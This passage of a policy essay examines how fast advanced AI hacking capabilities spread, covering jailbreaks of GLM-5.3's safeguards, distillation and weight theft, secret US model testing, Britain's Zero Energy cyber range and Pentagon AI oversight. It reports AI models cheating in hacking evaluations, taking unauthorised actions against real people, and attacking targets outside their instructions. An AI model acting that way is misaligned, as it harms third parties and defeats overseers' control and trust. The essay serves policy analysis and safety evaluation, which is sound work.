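The gap in the hardest tasks shrank within weeks. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it could build complete attacks on its own. According to the Straits Times, GLM-5.3 had a success rate of 12 per cent in these tests, compared with 14 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time.

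Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and argues for restrictions on such models. Outside tests support the claim that GLM-5.3 is dangerous, but place it further behind the leading models. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, compared with 9 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a similar but not identical test. Even so, GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, sooner than Anthropic's June forecast suggested.

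Price matters too, especially to criminals. AISI estimates that one full run of its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models that GLM-5.2 roughly matched.

Moonshot took a different approach with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the best open-weight model in the world. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights, which are now available on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page. This is more promising than a safeguard that only tells a capable model to refuse, because there is less ability left to unlock. The protection would last only until someone trained the skill back in, which a determined group with the weights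 could try to do.

### Stolen weights and copied answers

A rival could skip the research by stealing a model's weights, which are stored as computer files. The thief could then run the model at once, without the tacit knowledge needed to train it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND researchers identified 38 ways to attack the systems that hold weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware. They judged that protecting weights against the most capable states would require security measures that did not yet exist.

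The best-known losses of model weights came from trusted recipients. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted the files on a public forum about a week later. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked one of the French company's models. Neither model was among the most capable of its day, so these cases are weak evidence of how well the leading companies protect their best models.

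Spies have also targeted the knowledge of how to build AI. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While secretly working with companies in China, Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its large computing clusters. The files could have helped someone train a model, though they did not contain a finished one.

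A developer can copy a model without a break-in by sending it a large number of questions and training another model to imitate the replies, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, and attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot.

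How much the copying helped is uncertain. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Anthropic's models clearly contributed to Kimi K3's gains but explains nowhere near all of them. Many of the gains came from the model's size. It has about 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open model at the time. Mowshowitz's best guess was that it trailed the best closed models by six months.

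The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at building attacks. A distilled model can only imitate the answers it receives, so Kimi K3 would have learned little about hacking if the model it learned from refused to help with it. Safeguards against misuse would then also slow the spread of the capability to other models. This explanation is hard to test from outside, and GLM-5.3's results show that a developer can close much of the gap within weeks of Kimi K3's release, whatever method it uses.

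In AI, the choice of channel makes the clearest difference to distillation. A company that sells access to its model has to let strangers see the answers. A defence agency that runs a model on a classified network does not, but it gives up the civilian customers who pay for the research and the defenders who might use the model.

The formula gives a rough idea of what better security could achieve. A typical lag of 5.5 months corresponds to a combined rate of about 2.2 per year. This figure is *L* + *R*, because the measured lag already reflects any theft and copying. If we assume, purely for illustration, that theft and copying account for a quarter of it, stopping both completely would lengthen the lag to about 7.3 months. Defenders would gain nearly two months, which is useful but far less than the years that secrecy added to the American monopoly on the bomb.

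### Has AI made rediscovery faster?

The 2017 estimates cover a period when people did most of the searching for software flaws. AI has made the search much easier. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme, used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A spy agency that had found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw in the 1990s might reasonably have expected to keep it secret for decades more.

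Software makers often publish the code for a fix before their users receive the update, and an attacker can study that code to work out what was wrong. In an October 2026 study, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes showed where to look, so this was not independent rediscovery. But it does mean that publishing a safeguard can now reveal the capability very quickly, which is the main weakness of the split route.

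Researchers could test rediscovery directly by repeating the count by Herr and colleagues for flaws reported in 2026 and checking whether more of them have two finders. There is good reason to expect an increase, because thousands of people can now give the same model the same program to examine and are likely to get many of the same results. The formula assumes that discoveries are independent, but these would not be, since a single improvement in a popular model could expose many flaws that had long been kept secret.

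With a leak rate of 0.2, raising the rediscovery rate *R* from 0.2 to 2 would cut expected exclusive possession from 2.5 years to about five and a half months. The higher rate is hypothetical, but such an increase would weaken the case for keeping flaws secret, as the NSA did with the one behind EternalBlue. It would also matter who rediscovered the flaw. If a maintainer finds it first and users install the fix, the secret loses its value without anyone being attacked.

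## Testing frontier AI models in public or in secret

Much of the evidence on how far open-weight models trail closed ones comes from tests published by two civilian government bodies, CAISI in the US Commerce Department and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In June 2026 the US government gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the leading role in testing AI models for hacking ability and classified the process. Officials also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. AISI kept publishing, and at least one of its reports seems to cover a model that also went through the American process.

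### CAISI before the order

The Biden administration set up CAISI as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It could not require companies to submit their models, so it relied on their cooperation. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since its early days, and it became the federal government's main unit for testing AI. It evaluated the most capable models before release and told the public what they could do.

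CAISI did some of this work with Britain's AI Security Institute, which lists joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from November 2024, and OpenAI's o1, from that December. CAISI also published research on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to examine whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate".

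### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, three departments had 60 days to set up a new testing process: the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA, the civilian cyber security agency). The process works like this:

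1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on passes the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that passes becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.
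4. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The order also states that nothing in these provisions authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Trump refused to sign an earlier draft that allowed 90 days, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, White House adviser David Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

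Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objected that developers can decline the program but not the label. The NSA applies the label using a benchmark that the developer can neither see nor contest. The order attaches no penalty to the label, but a company might still worry about what it could lead to. Ten days after the signing, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models.

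The order does not mention CAISI. It mentions CAISI's parent, NIST, only as the body through which the agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary. Some officials believe the order gives a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal report citing people familiar with the matter.

Other parts of the order are meant to spread protection widely. The Treasury, working with the NSA and CISA, must form a clearinghouse that finds and confirms software flaws and helps distribute patches. CISA must make defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain. In the terms of the safeguard lead, the government is trying to shorten *s*, the wait for protection, while keeping its knowledge of the danger to itself. But the clearinghouse distributes repairs to ordinary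 software, not the methods for making AI models harder to misuse that a tester of those models is well placed to learn about.

### From June to November

A week after the signing, the Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. CAISI would keep testing models for the government, according to the report, which relied on unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman did not address the pause in her reply to the newspaper, but said that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

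The pause was not complete at first. In July CAISI and AISI still published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which covered its hacking ability. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), complained in a letter that CAISI had reportedly dropped propaganda and censorship from its latest reports on Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also cited reports that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

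The agencies finished their testing framework on schedule, by the beginning of August, and kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part. The White House told Semafor that it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. People familiar with the matter told Politico that the framework would cover only the top models from American developers.

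The NSA seems to want access to all AI models, which a voluntary scheme for models above a threshold cannot guarantee. In late August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director wanted this access but would not say which companies were participating.

One participant, OpenAI, has identified itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its new Astra model for review and called the process "productive". It is not known what the reviewers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

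In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

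By November the centre was in a weak position. It had lost two directors since spring, one of them after four days, and the head of NIST was filling in. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reports that it had stopped publishing research. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or bury its findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence, and perhaps more money.

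### A chemistry test in the open

CAISI's name did appear on one public result that autumn. In October Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, released DualChem, a benchmark on a subject the government chose. It was the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale AI and CAISI had announced in February 2025.

DualChem has 600 questions that a chemist might ask for good or bad reasons. For example, someone might ask how to synthesise a protein, a process that can make a helpful or harmful material. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, which are easier for a model to recognise. Scale tested about 30 leading models on DualChem. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, they answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67 per cent correctly.

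The results on safeguards were more worrying. Models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from those of human experts, and the models usually answered even questions they had identified as possibly dual-use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

Any developer can read that finding and check its own model for the same fault. But DualChem is only a partial exception to the halt, because a private company announced it under an agreement that predates the order by more than a year. It also covers chemistry, while the classified benchmark covers hacking.

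### Britain's Zero Energy test

Britain's AI testing is civilian but has ties to an intelligence agency. AISI is part of the science and technology ministry, and it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC belongs to GCHQ, the intelligence agency that kept public-key encryption secret for almost 28 years.

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against "well-defended systems" and planned to build harder simulations to find out, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI published the results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulation so far, on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

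Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and the NCSC helped review the design. The work took five months. In earlier simulations AISI had left a weak route for the model to find, but this time it did not deliberately leave one.

The network has three separately managed parts, for corporate, administrative and research computers. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and software that watches each computer for attacks. The model starts on a machine with hacking tools and a network connection but no login details. It has to recover the scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research computers. On Windows, an attacker can often use this in place of the password, so recovering it amounts to taking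 control.

AISI tested three OpenAI models and gave them the objective with no further guidance:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve attempts do not prove that the model always succeeds. If its true success rate were 78 per cent, it would still win all twelve about one time in 20:

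0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

The two Astra models got in using an approach new to AISI. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

The test also had a serious flaw, because a misconfigured router let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network. AISI had intended the models to break into the outward-facing machines first, but they could reach protected internal servers without doing so. The result is therefore good evidence of what these models can do once they are inside a network, but weak evidence that they can break into one.

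Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists further caveats from the technical report. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Nobody monitored the network or responded to the attack, so the test only partly answers the April question about well-defended systems. AISI had also disabled a Windows feature that isolates login secrets because it worked badly in the simulation, which may have made credentials easier to steal. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

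Some of the tests' limits may cause the results to understate what the models can do. A bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could all improve a model's results, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. AISI described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

### Reasons to keep tests secret

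A commentator at Semafor makes the fullest public case for the American approach, and sees the framework's purpose as "giving the US government a head start on what's coming". That head start could be valuable for both cyber attack and defence, "something you'd want to keep private anyway". The commentator concedes that secret tests don't inspire confidence, and notes that governments don't approve medicines or cars in secret.

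Britain got a head start on the public even though it published its test results. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI ran its tests between 10 and 13 November, on a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI published its own safety report on the model on 17 November, and AISI published its results on 1 December. The British government could study the results for up to 18 days before the public saw them, and it would only have had to delay publication to get longer.

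Keeping AISI's tests secret would also not have hidden the main fact about the model, because OpenAI's own report had already put it in "Critical," the company's highest category for hacking. Secret testing has more intelligence value when the developer has not announced what a model can do, or that it exists, but the British case does not cover that situation.

A second reason for secrecy is that a test may reveal how to attack something. Zero Energy's company is fictional, so its layout does not lead an attacker to a real victim. But the models invented techniques that could be dangerous to describe in full if they work on ordinary Windows networks. A tester could publish the score and the caveats but withhold those details until software makers have fixed the weaknesses.

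The NSA may find it harder to publish its benchmark tasks. If they include real software flaws that the agency has kept secret, as it once kept the one behind EternalBlue, publishing the tasks would reveal those flaws. Whether the benchmark includes any is classified. Even if it does, the agency could release a model's overall score without the tasks.

The remaining argument for secrecy is that publishing a test can make it less reliable. The test can end up in a model's training data, and the model then scores well because it has seen the answers. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that a government needs its own tests for this reason, with questions "held out" so that it can "trust the results". Open models lag further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones, which suggests that the problem is real.

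But the argument applies only to the test questions. Scale published DualChem's results while withholding test data. AISI described Zero Energy's design in a public report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but developers can't use a description to practise on the network itself. A future model could still learn from the description roughly what to expect, so testers that publish probably have to replace their tests more often. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the models solved it on its first use. Publishing therefore seems a minor reason for replacing tests compared with how quickly the models improve.

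### Reasons to publish them

The usual scientific argument for publication is that other people can find mistakes. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, Mingyan Liu applies this argument to the order. The NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, with "no outside validation". Liu fears that nobody with the relevant expertise would be able to catch errors.

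Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, but does not ask for full publication. The centres' staff already do classified work and don't depend on money from AI companies. The agencies would still make the final decision. This would catch some mistakes without releasing anything, though it would take more time and staff. It would not help developers or researchers outside the cleared group, just as wartime secrecy orders cut off unconnected companies.

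Zero Energy shows how much such mistakes can matter. Without the router error, the models would have had to break in from outside, and nobody yet knows whether they could have. AISI disclosed the error itself, so outsiders did not have to catch it, and publication let everyone else discount the result by the right amount. The NSA could make a similar error and correct it internally, but a developer who received only the verdict "covered" would have no way to know.

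Publication also allowed outsiders to correct the press coverage. Some reports said the model did in five hours what took humans five months. Thesis9 pointed out that the model spent five hours passing the test, while humans spent five months building it. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur called Zero Energy's network "weakly defended", but AISI had used that description for its April simulation. Readers can find this error by checking AISI's post, but they have no source against which to check the Journal's reporting of what unnamed officials think about a secret framework.

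A verdict alone also doesn't show how an agent reached its result. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to look only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can make a huge mistake on the way to the right result, and only a record of its steps would reveal it. Developers also need that record to fix dangerous behaviour. The NSA may well share such records with developers, since the order allows it, but the government decides whether to do so.

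In a letter of 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, argued that open findings benefit "future researchers" and nurture "the entire research ecosystem" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. As an example of CAISI's usefulness, he cited its work on DeepSeek, which helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

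AISI's record supports Budd's point about researchers. In 2026 it published problems with testing as well as scores. It reported in July that models had cheated in all its hacking evaluations. It later disclosed that AI agents in one of its tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it described how it had tightened security, and then examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked a software supplier without permission. Other testers face the same danger and can learn from these reports. If an agent escaped from a classified test, testers without clearance might go on making the same mistake, like the Oak Ridge staff who stored uranium without knowing how water affects neutrons.

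Zero Energy is still limited as a shared baseline, though, because AISI has run only OpenAI's models on it. AISI plans to get comparable results for other companies' models.

A British case illustrates the argument from defenders' needs. When AISI published its result, Peter Haigh of the NCSC issued accompanying advice. He wrote that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks by themselves. Using AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail by four to six months, he expected open models to reach similar hacking ability during 2027. He advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, install patches within hours instead of days, and take systems off the internet if they cannot patch or monitor them.

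This gives a hospital or a bank a rough date for *c*, when others get the capability. A lag of four to six months from OpenAI's mid-November launch would put *c* between mid-March and mid-May 2027. A security manager can use that estimate to ask the board for money.

A government could give the same advice on the basis of a secret test. Haigh said that none of it was new, only more urgent, and it largely matches what CISA and other agencies already recommend. Publishing the test gives people more reason to believe the advice, but whether they will act faster is unknown, since the test came out only at the start of December.

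Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CBS News that the public "has a right to know" how the government interprets the law on these issues. His argument does not depend on speed. British practice satisfies this right better than American practice does, whether or not secrecy affects safety.

### How to tell whether secrecy slows safety work

It is not yet clear whether the American change has slowed safety work. CAISI lost its directors in the same months that it lost permission to publish, and it already had little money, so it might have published less anyway. Congress could test these explanations without seeing classified results by asking how many evaluations CAISI has completed since June and when it finished each one. A growing number of finished reports would suggest that CAISI is publishing less because of the White House's instruction,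 while a small number would make its budget and leadership more likely causes.

A delay in publishing is also not the same as a delay in safety. The better measure is *s*, with the clock starting when a tester discovers a weakness. Researchers could compare it before and after June 2026 for hacking, where testing became classified, and for chemistry, where some of it stayed public. Suppose, with invented figures, that *s* rose from six months to ten for hacking and from six to seven for chemistry. The rise in chemistry would reflect whatever else had changed, so the effect of secrecy would be:

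(10 − 6) − (7 − 6) = 3 months

The comparison would be imperfect because the pause on CAISI's reports covered more than hacking, and the two fields may differ in other ways. American developers also read AISI's reports, so if *s* did not rise, it might be because secrecy was harmless or because Britain had published what the United States withheld.

GPT-6 Astra allows a more direct comparison, because it is very probably the Astra model that OpenAI submitted to the American reviewers, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested it before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its instructions more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI had turned off the safeguards designed to block such attacks and simulated every action, so nothing real was harmed. From 28 September,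 other developers could use this result to look for the same behaviour in their own models.

If the American reviewers also saw the weakness, the dates when they told OpenAI and when any other company heard of it would show what harm, if any, classification did in this case. Secrecy would be harder to defend if the reviewers had found a weakness months before outsiders did, and another company had released a model with the same fault in the meantime. Evidence that they had passed their findings to every affected developer within days, with enough detail to fix the problem, would support secrecy. The government holds the records that would show which happened, and it could release the dates without the findings.

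## Safety practice when armed forces adopt civilian AI

Test results improve safety only if the people who use a model act on them. Armed forces now get much of their most capable AI from companies, so in principle they could adopt the companies' safety techniques at the same time. The US military was slow to adopt an earlier civilian technology, collision warning equipment for aircraft, even though none of it was secret. Airliners had to carry the equipment about ten years before the Air Force's deadline for its own transport aircraft.

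### Warning systems on transport aircraft

A ground-proximity warning system sounds an alarm when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. The original version measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, and US regulators required it on large airliners from the mid-1970s. A later version compares the aircraft's position with a stored map, so it can also warn of a mountain ahead. A collision warning system (TCAS) exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if one comes too close. Congress ordered it in 1987, and airlines had to fit it to passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats by the end of 1993. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm) credits it with preventing several catastrophic accidents.

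In 1994 James Albright, then a budget officer at the Pentagon, tried to get collision warning for some of the Air Force's VIP aircraft, hoping to extend it later to all its transports. Albright (2012) recalls in *Case Study C-141 65-9405 & Luftwaffe 74* that a general refused because pilots already had "a window and a set of eyes". Albright tells the story twice and seems to describe a different general each time, but the reason is the same in both.

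Two accidents in 1996 changed the Pentagon's priorities. In April an Air Force passenger jet hit a hillside near Dubrovnik, Croatia, killing Commerce Secretary Ron Brown and 34 other people. In August a C-130 transport supporting a presidential trip hit a mountain near Jackson Hole, Wyoming, killing all nine on board. According to Sherman's *Safer Flying in the Military* (2000), the Pentagon responded by requiring the latest versions of both warning systems by the end of 2005. The rule covered troop, passenger, cargo and refuelling aircraft.

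On 13 September 1997, before most of that work was done, an American C-141 transport and a German air force Tupolev collided at 35,000 feet off the coast of Namibia, killing all 33 people on the two aircraft. Neither aircraft had collision warning equipment, according to The Mobility Forum's *Remembering the Crew of the 1997 Midair Collision* (2021). The German crew was at the wrong altitude and air traffic controllers had failed to pass on vital messages, so the head of the American investigation did not count the missing equipment as a cause, but he thought it could have prevented the accident. Albright says the Air Force finally paid for the equipment after the collision.

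The Air Force installed a collision-warning system on the last of its 126 operational C-5 transports on 31 October 2002, nearly nine years after the deadline for airlines. Bunko (2002) reports in *C-5 fleet safer with anti-collision upgrade* that the system had by then warned C-5 crews of dangerously close aircraft twice.

The military was not always behind civilian operators, though, because the civilian rules at first covered only passenger aircraft:

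| System | Deadline for US civilian aircraft | Deadline for Air Force transports |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning, passenger aircraft | End of 1993 | 2003 |
| Collision warning, cargo aircraft | Start of 2005 | 2003 |
| Ground-proximity warning with a terrain map | March 2005 | 2005 |

At a U.S. House hearing, a witness said that officials were still considering a pilots' union petition to require collision warning on cargo aircraft. Cargo airlines had no passengers to demand it and no rule requiring it, so their position was much like the Air Force's. The long delay therefore seems to have depended on who could compel an operator to act, as well as on military attitudes.

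Once the Pentagon decided to act, it moved faster by buying commercial equipment instead of writing its own specification. By October 2000 it had fitted the equipment to more than 600 of at least 1,500 aircraft. The manufacturers made modest changes for military flying. For example, aircraft in formation fly close together on purpose, and a landing on an aircraft carrier can register as a crash on the ground-proximity system. Sherman relies heavily on the manufacturers for this account.

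Civilian authorities also had some influence, because an aircraft without modern equipment risked losing access to the most efficient flight routes. Bunko reports that international air traffic rules required the C-5 installation. Civilian AI regulators don't control anything that the armed forces need in the same way.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy

Armed forces can now adopt a civilian AI model much faster than they could refit a fleet of aircraft. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force. The strategy set new timelines and required his department to measure how each new AI capability affects its missions, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

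Hegseth also changed what the Pentagon means by responsible AI. Since 2020 the term had meant developing and using AI according to a set of ethical principles. Under the new strategy, it also means using models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. A developer's restriction on dangerous uses can therefore count against its model when the Pentagon chooses a supplier.

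In a speech that month, Hegseth argued that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system behaves as people intend.

The Pentagon has adopted commercial AI quickly. GenAI.mil, its internal platform for commercial models, grew from 80,000 users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, about 43 per cent of the department's workforce, according to Pentagon figures in *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). Only 19.5 per cent of American companies were using AI in May, according to a Census Bureau survey cited by Fortune (2026). The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the Pentagon's counts people, some of whom may have logged in only once, and the survey's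 counts companies.

Much of this use is for office work, such as drafting personnel evaluations. But on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put more tools on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Under that wording, the limit on military use is the law rather than the developer's own policy.

In the autumn the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to use his preferred term for AI. The office's job is to give troops AI tools "at speed and scale", according to the announcement reproduced by Soldier Systems Daily (2026). Vincent (2026) reports that the redesigned website named only two of the office's leaders. Spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for following a battle and analysing intelligence.

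This makes it harder to pass safety information in either direction. A company that finds a fault in its model needs to know whom to tell, and Congress needs to know whom to question. Britain's defence ministry, by contrast, published a report on its responsible AI work, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which describes an expert panel that has advised the ministry on AI ethics since 2021. Such a report gives outsiders something to check, though publishing it doesn't make a ministry's AI safer.

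### The GAO survey

The GAO looked at whether the Pentagon was following its own guidance. In 2021, the department set out six "tenets" of responsible AI, which cover areas such as oversight, staff training and checking that a system does what its users need. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks.

The GAO asked ten parts of the department, including armed services and defence agencies, about one AI project each. The projects included systems for recognising targets and AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the fullest breakdown of the answers:

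- Six officials had identified risks in using the system in military operations, and four had not.
- Four said that none of the requirements for their project matched the responsible AI tenets.
- Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.
- All ten had taken at least one step towards proper oversight of their project, and nine had set up or started to set up an oversight body.

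The six officials who found risks may be the least worrying of these, because they had looked for them. A team developing a military AI system that reports no operational risks may have a harmless system, or may not have searched hard enough. The answers on requirements and monitoring are harder to excuse. Contractors build and test to the requirements, so a principle left out of them may have little effect on the product. Without monitoring, a system that passed its tests may start to fail unnoticed when the enemy changes its equipment or tactics.

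Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, told NPR that the tenets came in a memo rather than a formal instruction. The department had signalled that its staff should follow them, but a project manager who ignores them does not break any rule.

The Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help these teams, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials doubted they would fill the rest during a reorganisation. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's biography of the division's chief, *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, the division writes technical tools and policies for the whole department. It also leads the department's red teaming of frontier AI, which means attacking the most capable models to find their weaknesses.

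In August 2025 the division's parent office stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary and moved under the department's research chief, Emil Michael, a leading advocate of faster adoption. A research chief can give safety staff a say in projects from the start, but has less reason than an independent office to let them delay a project.

By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished. A council where the different parts of the department discuss responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that officials in four parts of the department told the GAO that more collaboration could have helped solve problems they had in that period. So safety techniques were spreading poorly inside the military channel, even between offices of the same department,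 which had no need to keep them from a rival. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) had found a related gap across the government that spring, and urged agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones.

The survey itself is too small to describe the whole department. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and believed the true number was higher, so the GAO examined fewer than 3 per cent of them. Even if it had picked ten at random, the results would be compatible with very different situations:

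| Answer | In the sample | Plausible range for all projects if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|
| Identified operational risks | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| No requirements matched the tenets | 4 of 10 | 12% to 74% |
| Did not know whether monitoring would continue | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The sample was not random, and the GAO warned that the results do not show how widespread these problems are. Some projects were also at an early stage, when a team might reasonably not have decided on monitoring yet.

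Officials answered the questions between June and August 2025, before Hegseth's strategy and before most GenAI.mil users had joined. The survey can therefore serve as a baseline for judging the new policy, but it does not show the policy's effects. It also has no civilian comparison, and a survey of ten hospitals or banks might find the same gaps.

The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and to deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by late October. The GAO argues that both steps would help the Pentagon move faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the GAO linked the shortage to the department's wider ambitions on the grounds that responsible practices speed up adoption. The Pentagon had itself recognised in its 2022 plan that soldiers may refuse to use a system they don't trust.

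### Do a developer's limits travel with its model?

The Pentagon can write its own safety rules, but a developer may also want to set some for its product. Anthropic tried to do this with Claude, which the US military was already using on classified networks, by prohibiting its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the company to remove these limits, and it refused.

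In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The decision ended the company's military contracts and barred defence contractors from using its technology in Pentagon work, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

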